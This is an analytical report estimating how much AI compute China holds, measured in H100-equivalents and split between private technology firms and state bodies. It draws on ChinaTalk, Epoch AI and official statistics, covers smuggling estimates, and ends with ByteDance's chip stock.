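# Who holds China's AI chips: private technology firms compared with state laboratories and state computing hubs

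## Whose chips are compared, and in what unit

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The capacity of these chips is called AI compute, and it limits how large a model a developer can make and how many people can use it. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which Nvidia chips Chinese customers may buy, and it has changed the restrictions several times. China's own chip industry has grown since then. Its clear leader is the telecoms-equipment maker Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend. Chinese regulators have also begun to block some Nvidia chips.

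Inside China, private technology firms bought or rented most of the Nvidia chips, while state laboratories, state-owned telecom companies and government-backed data centres increasingly rely on Ascend and other Chinese chips. It is hard to establish which group holds more computing power because nobody publishes a register of chip holdings, and most figures for a single company come from leaks, analysts or inference. Chip counts alone are also a poor measure of computing power, since one Nvidia H100 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as one H20, the version Nvidia designed for China.

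### Private firms, the state and Huawei

Four private firms matter most. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. Alibaba runs online shopping sites and China's best-known cloud business, and Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games division. DeepSeek is a far smaller AI laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous for models that anyone can download. The three large firms rent computing to customers, so those customers use some of the chips the firms own.

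The state side includes research institutes that central or local government founded or mainly funds, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. It also includes the state telecom carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which build data centres and rent out computing. Cities and provinces pay for computing centres that serve universities, start-ups and local industry. Some of these centres are in the eight "national hubs", regions that the central government has designated for data centres. Private firms build data centres in these regions too.

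Huawei fits neither the private group nor the state group. Its employees legally own nearly all of it through a trade-union committee, and no ministry holds shares. Yet Beijing's effort to replace foreign AI chips depends on Huawei more than on any other company. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of the AI compute made by Chinese chipmakers. Huawei also both sells and holds chips. In 2025 it told customers that it could sell them 200,000 of its 910C chips by the end of the year, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud unit, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

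It is unclear how Huawei distributes the rest. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that his firm had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. "Allocation" may mean only that Huawei rations a product it cannot make fast enough, or it may mean that officials have a say in who gets the chips. It is safest to count each Ascend chip under its buyer and to keep Huawei's own cloud separate from both groups.

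The make of a chip does not reveal its owner either. Meituan, a private food-delivery company, reports that it trained a model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Cunningham finds technically feasible. Privately owned chips also do work for the state. Alibaba Cloud runs the Zhenwu 810E, a processor made by Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, in clusters of 10,000. TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) reports that customers of those clusters include the state-owned State Grid and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

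Public data rarely separate chips held by private firms from those held by state laboratories and computing hubs. The main public source on ownership, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, has a "China" category that groups all purchases by mainland Chinese companies through official channels. This category does not mean government ownership, and it pools all Ascend chips without naming buyers.

### Ordered, owned, installed, rented, in use

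A headline that a company "has" 100,000 chips can refer to any of five stages or arrangements, and the numbers differ widely between them.

Ordered chips may never arrive, because a regulator in either country can block the sale. In December 2025 the US government decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Licences followed, but Epoch AI found that shipments had still not begun when Nvidia closed its books for the quarter ending in January 2026. A newspaper count of H200 orders from that winter would therefore have included chips that no Chinese company had. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count the country's whole supply, leaves out the pending H200 orders for this reason.

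The best estimates of chip ownership are based on deliveries. Epoch AI works mostly from the revenue that chip vendors report, which they book when hardware reaches their immediate customer. That customer is often a firm that assembles servers, and the eventual owner receives the machines later. Smuggled chips don't appear in Nvidia's China revenue, and Epoch AI counts them separately.

Installing the chips, with power, cooling and network cables, then takes weeks or months. CoreWeave, a large American cloud company with a strong incentive to move quickly, indicated in early 2025 that about three months passed between buying chips and earning money from them.

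When chips are rented, the company that uses them is not the company that owns them. ChinaTalk counts a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which links ByteDance with the American cloud company Oracle, as part of the overseas compute available to China. As of early 2026, US rules allowed this kind of offshore rental. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Both choices are reasonable, but adding an ownership figure to a rental figure can count the same chips twice.

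Use is the hardest stage to observe from outside. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate series that estimates the compute leading developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. A chip in use can also run at a fraction of its rated speed. For Meituan's training run, Cunningham assumes that the chips made progress for 40 to 75% of the elapsed time and reached 30% of their rated speed during that time. Together, those assumptions imply that the run got 12 to 22% of the chips' rated capacity. Nvidia clusters also fall well short of their rated capacity, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that Chinese chips are worse.

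### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer feeds it trillions of fragments of text, called tokens. After each batch, the chips calculate how to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meituan's model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 10²⁵, operations. Thousands of chips have to share that work and exchange results constantly, and one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others.

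Inference means running a trained model for users, and it has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, they generate the answer one token at a time and must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

During decode, a chip serving one user spends nearly all its time waiting for data. As a rough example, take a model with 48 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To write one token, the chip must move 48 gigabytes out of memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can do this, as 3.35 terabytes per second, so the transfer takes about 14 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes the same chip a twentieth of a millisecond. Operators reduce this wasted time by answering many users at once, so that one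 transfer serves all of them, but memory bandwidth usually remains the limit in inference, while raw processing power is usually the limit in training. The think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) makes the same distinction.

Whether a chip can train large models or is good only at inference matters when comparing holders, because their needs differ. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users and can immediately use a chip that is good only at inference. A state laboratory that wants to build a large model from scratch gets much less from the same chip.

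### The H100-equivalent

To add unlike chips together, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, written H100e:

**H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion)**

"8-bit" describes how much memory each number takes up. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speeds because AI companies now widely run models in that format and the major laboratories also train in it. It compares chips with the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For a chip that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, it divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed.

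Chinese official statistics measure computing power in PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) or EFLOPS (10¹⁸) rather than H100e. One EFLOPS equals about 505 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic and about 1,010 in 16-bit, so if an official total does not specify the format, its conversion to H100e could be off by a factor of two.

Most of the ratios below come from dividing ChinaTalk's H100e totals by its unit counts. The ranges and the Ascend 950 figures are based on specifications collected by Epoch AI and by the engineer Glenn Lockwood.

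| Chip | Maker | H100e per chip | Sale in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 2020 to October 2022 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 0.32 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | February 2024 to April 2025; later only under US licence |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 | US approval in December 2025; no shipments by late January 2026 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 (0.28–0.40) | No US cut-off; in volume by 2024 |
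| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 (0.76–0.81) | No US cut-off; small numbers in 2024, volume in 2025 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 0.41–0.52, by version | No US cut-off; from early 2026 |
| Zhenwu 810E | T-Head (Alibaba) | 0.15 | No US cut-off; public launch in January 2026 |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit speed. The chip also lacks FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses to train its models, so DeepSeek has had to convert them to a different 8-bit format to run them on the 910C. The newer Ascend 950 supports FP8 but scores lower than the 910C because Huawei shrank the silicon to get more working chips from each wafer.

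The T-Head figure has the least support. It equals the H20's, and it seems to be based on little more than a comparison with the H20 that TechNode attributes to industry insiders. T-Head's newer M890 is even less well documented. Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* gives it 0.6 PFLOPS at 16-bit, calls it comparable to an A100 and also rates it three times as fast as an H20. Those descriptions conflict, since they imply about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.45 H100e respectively.

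### A million H20s

Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, which makes a convenient example. Each performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

1,000,000 × 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 150,000 H100e

150,000 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 195,000 Ascend 910Cs

On paper, a private firm with a million H20s has as much compute as a state-directed cluster of 195,000 Ascend 910Cs, but hardly any buyer would treat the two as equal.

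The H20s are worth much more for inference than the formula implies. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to satisfy the export rules but kept its memory bandwidth high, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than a full H100 at serving users. Each H20 also has more memory bandwidth than a 910C, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, so a million H20s have more than five times the total bandwidth of the 195,000 Ascends. The advantage shrinks in prefill, where arithmetic speed matters more, and the owner has to house, power and connect five times as many chips.

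The Ascends are probably equivalent to fewer than 150,000 H100s, because the formula doesn't account for software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a mature software layer. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much younger and leaves more of the hardware idle. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* puts the 910C at 0.6 of an H100 in inference. At that rate, the 195,000 Ascends would do the inference work of about 117,000 H100s.

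Huawei's Ascend chips seem to lag further behind Nvidia's in training. Cunningham's model estimates that one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, does eight to ten times the training work of an Ascend 910C or 950, compared with about five times the raw arithmetic. These figures are modelled, but laboratories' disclosures also suggest that Ascend is weaker for training. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose documents recorded training on Ascend. Other laboratories, including DeepSeek, reportedly train on Ascend without disclosing it.

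The formula also leaves out the links between chips, which determine how well thousands of them work as one machine. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing those links, so both score the same as the unrestricted originals. The Zhenwu 810E counts as half an A800 in H100e, yet Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) reports that its links carry 700 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the A800.

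An owner also cannot simply pool the chips that the formula adds together. Chips from different makers use different software, number formats and network protocols, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across several makes. An owner with 50,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and 50,000 H100e of Ascend chips can run experiments on one set and serve users on the other, but in practice it has only 50,000 H100e for its largest training run.

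## China's total AI compute and what can be assigned to an owner

The fullest public estimate of China's AI compute comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. In spring 2026 it tried to count the chips available to Chinese companies through every channel, legal or illegal, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. More than a third of that is in data centres outside mainland China, which Chinese companies use remotely.

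### Counting the supply

| Channel | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count because Nvidia and its American rival AMD are public companies and disclose a good deal about their sales to China. Nvidia sold Chinese customers roughly 198,000 A100s before the first export controls, then 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and almost 1.5 million H20s. The H20s make up more than three-quarters of these chips but only about half of their total H100e. AMD's sales add 22,000 H100e. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.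 Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk uses here, thinks 10 to 20% of A100s went to China.

For chips made in China, ChinaTalk takes Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's sales, about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, and adds figures for nine smaller makers. The total is 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei accounts for 701,000. The next largest makers are Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head (about 70,000), Cambricon (44,000), Hygon (27,000) and Baidu's chip arm Kunlunxin (26,000). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it produced, which would make the total too high if Huawei has unsold stock. The counts for several small makers stop in mid-2025, which lowers the total.

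There are no sales figures for smuggled chips, so ChinaTalk had to estimate how many reached China. For 2024 it used the median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). For 2025 ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, and took the median result, 312,000 H100e. That median had been 240,000 until news broke of a single alleged smuggling case worth about $2.5 billion.

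The remote figure is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known overseas project, the largest of which is a cluster serving ByteDance, then multiplied the result to account for undiscovered access. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Remote access is probably growing fast. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the South China Morning Post, puts it at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the data-centre capacity that China's large technology firms lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That capacity excludes hundreds of thousands of chips the firms rent from Western clouds.

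The distance between Chinese developers and the overseas chips hardly matters for large training runs, because during training the chips exchange data mostly with one another, inside one site. ChinaTalk doubts that the developers can use the chips for such runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader who commented on the article named a likelier obstacle, China's restrictions on sending user data abroad.

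ChinaTalk seems to have calculated the range for the total by summing the low ends of the four estimates to get 1.75 million H100e and the high ends to get 4.8 million. This gives a correct 90% range only if all four estimates err in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, the true range is narrower. However, the count ignores chips that have burnt out, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the total has the right order of magnitude.

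### Counting the demand

A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the work that China's AI chips do and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared numbers only after both had finished. The demand-side calculation has four steps:

1. Serving users takes about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers account for 50,000 of this, the largest single item. Recommendation algorithms take another 30,000.
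2. Inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so the country needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or 431,000 H100e, to do that work.
3. Training and research use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip runs for four months a year at 80% use, which is 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e. If only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use, the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

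The last step divides by an assumed fleet use of 20%, which multiplies the result by five. The 20% comes from conversations with experts and what the analyst describes as common wisdom. ChinaTalk considers 10 to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million at 10% to 1.9 million at 30%. The supply-side range of 1.8 to 4.8 million corresponds to fleet use of 31% at the low end and 12% at the high end. The plausible range is so wide that almost any supply-side estimate would have fallen within it.

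The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for most of the year. On average, 237,000 H100e are busy with inference and about 34,000 with training (298 million hours spread over a year). Dividing their sum by 20% gives a stock of about 1.4 million, half the published figure. The match between the two ChinaTalk numbers is therefore weak evidence that the supply-side count is right.

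### How much smuggling adds

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were diverted to China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists allege were diverted, about 282,000 H100e. It discounts this total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion becomes public. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000. Both methods include a small chance of very large totals, and averaging them pulls the combined median towards the higher estimate.

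Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the kind of chip. Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips, compared with ChinaTalk's 378,000, but Epoch AI also assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. For 2024, ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, although about a third of them were weaker A100s in CNAS's model. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100 equivalents.

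Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. About 141,000 H100e come from US prosecutors' charges against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Another 111,000 come from about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If these statements are right, the known alleged diversions fall by about 40%. Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

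Other evidence from late 2026 suggests higher numbers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. This is between 1.0 and 1.3 million H100e, at the ratios Epoch AI uses for American data centres, if it refers to the power of whole servers, and at least twice as many if it refers to the chips alone. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include most of 2026, when smuggling continued, so it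 doesn't directly contradict a median for the end of 2025.

Legal imports barely grew in the same period. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, almost a year after the US government decided to allow their sale.

### China's share of the world

ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e would be about 14% of the roughly 20 million in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The figures differ mainly because they cover different chips. Epoch AI's 5% includes Huawei chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. ChinaTalk's numbers for those same chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6% of the world total. The rest of ChinaTalk's total is smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.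 The similar results for the shared categories aren't independent confirmation, since ChinaTalk took most of these inputs from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of where chips ended up, regardless of who bought them. Based on customs records, it reports that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 is in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% is in the United States. ChinaTalk's three onshore channels total 1.82 million H100e, or 9% of 20 million, which is also close to Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, more than any of these estimates for all of China.

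### The official figures

China's government publishes its own total. The National Data Administration, the agency that oversees the national computing network, counted 1.59 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The agency's later figures are in 16-bit arithmetic, and the same format very probably applies here. An H100 performs 0.99 PFLOPS in that format, so:

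1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The official total is about 12% below ChinaTalk's onshore total of 1.82 million H100e, but it is unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips. If they didn't, the comparable ChinaTalk total is 1.37 million, about 240,000 below the official figure. Officials may also include older chips that ChinaTalk leaves out, and they presumably count chips installed in data centres, while ChinaTalk counts chips companies have acquired. The official total supports an estimate of 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e onshore, but we can't tell from it how much of that was smuggled.

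By the end of March 2026 the total had risen to 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 1.9 million H100e, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). New chips alone are unlikely to explain an increase of 290,000 H100e in three months. ChinaTalk credits Huawei with about 500,000 H100e of 910Cs over two years, and few if any licensed H200s had arrived by then. Some of the increase probably comes from chips that operators bought in 2025 and were still installing, or from data centres that reported for the first time.

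The earlier official figures are much harder to use. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put intelligent computing capacity at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, out of a total computing capacity of 280 EFLOPS. Officials gave about 780 EFLOPS for the middle of 2025, and the figure for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS. At face value, these figures imply that intelligent computing capacity grew almost ninefold in six months and nearly eighteenfold in a year.

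Chip sales show that the ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS, if measured in 16-bit arithmetic, is too low to be China's total. It equals about 91,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). By the end of 2024, Chinese companies had legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s equivalent to 217,000 H100e, and about a million H20s equivalent to another 150,000. The ministry's figure is about a quarter of those purchases, before counting any Ascend chips. Sales and smuggling estimates suggest that China's actual stock roughly tripled during 2025.

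The most likely explanation is a change in the number format. China Daily does not state the format of its 90 EFLOPS figure. Chinese statistics on general computing power usually use 32-bit numbers, and AI chips are far slower in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and 989 trillion in 16-bit. The Nvidia chips just listed total about 58 EFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic and about 360 in 16-bit by the same specifications. Smuggled chips and Ascends would bring the 32-bit total closer to 90. The ministry and the National Data Administration may also have surveyed different sets of data centres. Whatever the cause, a growth rate calculated from the 2024 figure to any later one mostly measures the change in how computing power was counted.

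### Private or state

None of these totals is split into private and state holdings. Epoch AI has left a breakdown of its single "China" category for future work, and it doesn't know how much the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with the official customers.

The official statistics do not help much either, because they break down capacity by region rather than by owner. They do give some idea of how much computing power the state can direct. By March 2026, a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72% of the national total. At the end of 2025, however, the platform could schedule work on only 110,000 PFLOPS, or 7% of national capacity, according to CCPIT.

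Lists of individual clusters look more promising, because a known cluster often has a known owner. Epoch AI keeps the main public list. The US Federal Reserve (2026) uses this list but treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and coverage of China is limited. Such a list would probably also overstate the public share, because local governments tend to announce the size of new computing centres, while a private firm has commercial reasons not to disclose its clusters, and legal reasons too if some of its chips are banned.

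Another approach is to look at who made the chips. Adding up ChinaTalk's onshore figures by maker, and counting the smuggled chips as Nvidia's, gives these shares:

| Maker | H100e in China | Share | Share without smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 893,000 | 49% | 32% |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 39% | 51% |
| Other Chinese makers | 204,000 | 11% | 15% |
| AMD | 22,000 | 1% | 2% |

Whether Nvidia or Huawei leads depends on the smuggling estimate, the weakest of the three onshore numbers. These shares cover everything acquired since 2020. Shares of a single year's sales look very different, because official Nvidia sales nearly stopped in 2025. The makers' shares are also little help in working out who owns the chips.

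Data on who owns the buildings helps a little in identifying who holds the chips. Everlyn and her co-authors at SemiAnalysis, who track more than 1,000 Chinese data centres, found that the state carriers own about a third of national capacity and that ByteDance occupies about a fifth, nearly all of it rented. SemiAnalysis measures capacity in power, and the national total of more than 24 gigawatts includes ordinary servers not used for AI. A stock of 1.8 million H100s would need about 2.7 gigawatts. China's actual mix of chips is less efficient and needs more power, but it still probably uses only a minority of the total. The two shares can also overlap, since a carrier may own a building that ByteDance fills with its own machines.

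It can be unclear who counts as the owner of smuggled chips. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the private developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Still, the totals make it likely that private firms have the use of more compute than state bodies do. The largest overseas projects that ChinaTalk names serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so private firms probably use most of the 1.03 million H100e accessed remotely, whoever owns the chips. If they used all of it and also held all the foreign chips bought legally, they would have the use of about 1.49 million H100e, or 52% of the national total. This assigns every smuggled chip and every chip made in China to state bodies. The first two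 assumptions somewhat overstate the private share, but assigning every Chinese-made chip to the state understates it far more, since Alibaba runs large clusters of its own processors and Huawei keeps some Ascends for its own cloud.

The result is closer inside mainland China, because chips rented abroad are excluded. Legally bought foreign chips make up only a quarter of the 1.82 million H100e onshore. Chinese-made chips make up half, and few of their buyers are known. To own a majority, state laboratories, carriers and local governments would need about 910,000 H100e, equal to every Ascend 910B and 910C in ChinaTalk's count plus another 210,000 H100e. State bodies certainly don't hold every Ascend, so they would also need large holdings of Nvidia or other Chinese chips.

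## ByteDance's chips at home and abroad

ByteDance probably uses more AI compute than any other private company in China. It is not publicly listed and does not publish how many chips it has. The two best-known press figures are a stockpile worth 100 billion yuan and purchases of 85 billion yuan in 2025. Both are too large to cover only Nvidia chips that reached mainland China.

### The H20 stockpile

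In December 2024 the market-research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance had ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, including H20s. Since Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, ByteDance's share of them was at most 23% if Omdia was right.

Demand jumped in early 2025, after DeepSeek's models became popular. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also expected the US government to restrict the H20, and together they asked Nvidia for about a million of the chips, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. One of Nikkei's sources valued the orders at more than $12 billion, or about $12,000 a chip. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth when the US government began to require a licence in April. This is consistent with estimates that put Nvidia's total H20 sales in China at almost 1.5 million, which leaves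 about 500,000 for early 2025, worth $6 billion at that price.

Later in April the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips and had sold some to Tencent and Alibaba. ByteDance called the report untrue, as Chen noted in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. If the whole stockpile consisted of H20s at Nikkei's price, the sum would be:

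$13.7 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 1.14 million H20s

ByteDance's supposed stockpile would be 76% of all the H20s that Nvidia ever sold in China, by ChinaTalk's count, leaving 350,000 for Tencent, Alibaba and every other customer. This is hard to believe, because the three firms together requested a million chips, fewer than that stockpile.

Assuming a different chip price doesn't solve the problem, because Epoch AI derived the 1.5 million figure mostly from Nvidia's revenue. If each chip cost less, the same revenue would mean more H20s in China as well as more in the stockpile, so ByteDance's share would stay at about three-quarters.

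The difference between Nvidia's price and what ByteDance paid could explain the discrepancy. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which add ordinary processors, memory and network equipment and charge for the complete machine. If ByteDance paid $18,000 per chip in a finished server, 100 billion yuan would buy about 760,000 H20s. That would be half the Chinese total, which is a large share but possible.

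The stockpile may also include other chips. Chen's article calls it H20s in the summary under the headline, but only "chips" in the text. ByteDance could have counted A100s, A800s and H800s from earlier years, or orders that Nvidia never delivered. Caijing may also have been wrong, although ByteDance did not say in its short denial which part it disputed. The most likely explanation is that the 100 billion yuan covered whole servers and several kinds of chip. In any case, that sum does not support an estimate of 1.1 million H20s.

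### From 85 billion yuan to $70 billion

The figure for 2025 has a similar problem. ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips that year, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That is twice the value of all 500,000 H20s that reached China in 2025. Even at $18,000 per chip, those H20s would have cost only $9 billion, and ByteDance did not buy all of them.

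Some of the money must therefore have gone to something else, possibly chips that arrived in 2024, deposits on orders that Nvidia couldn't fill, or computing abroad. The Information had earlier reported that ByteDance planned to spend more than $20 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, including up to $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips outside China. ByteDance denied this report too, according to Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*. If $7 billion of the $12 billion did go abroad, the remaining $5 billion would have bought about 280,000 H20s in finished servers, a more plausible number.

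ByteDance's planned spending then rose quickly:

| Date of plan | Year covered | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2026 | 160 billion yuan (about $24 billion) | Preliminary plan |
| May 2026 | 2026 | More than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Revised plan |
| August 2026 | 2026 | $70 billion | Under consideration |
| August 2026 | 2027 | $100 billion | Discussed, if business conditions stay good |

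The first two amounts come from Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. The last two come from Bloomberg, as reported in 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said $70 billion was more than double the previous year's total, which puts ByteDance's 2025 capital spending below $35 billion.

Larger budgets don't buy proportionally more chips. One of Feng's sources gave rising memory prices as a reason for the May increase, and the money also pays for buildings and power equipment. ByteDance also may not spend $70 billion. The company made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, so spending $70 billion in one year would far exceed its profits. But it can borrow, and by September banks had committed $29.6 billion to a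 loan for general corporate purposes, as 龙 reported in *字节跳动获得近300亿美元贷款 规模为亚洲今年以来第二大*.

ByteDance originally planned to spend 100 billion yuan, then about $14 billion, on H200s in 2026. US licences reportedly cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 of these chips (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). To spend $14 billion within that cap, ByteDance would have had to pay about $187,000 a chip, while whole racks of the much stronger B200 cost about $69,000 per chip in a Malaysian deal described below. The plan therefore assumed either a far higher cap or none.

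Feng reported that Beijing had still not approved H200 imports as of May. Grunewald puts the number of H200s in all of mainland China by November at 40,000, so the chip can have added at most 40,000 H100e to ByteDance's stock, and probably much less.

### An estimate for mainland China

ByteDance's share of the H20s gives a rough way to estimate its whole stock of legally bought Nvidia chips. A reasonable low case is a fifth, slightly below the 23% that Omdia's estimate would imply, because some of those 230,000 chips were not H20s. A reasonable high case is half, about the share ByteDance would have if Caijing's figure of 100 billion yuan were correct and the money was spent on complete H20 servers.

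Nvidia's legal sales of A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s to China come to about 441,000 H100e. If ByteDance had the same share of the older chips as of the H20s, its holdings were:

Low: 20% × 441,000 ≈ 90,000 H100e

High: 50% × 441,000 ≈ 220,000 H100e

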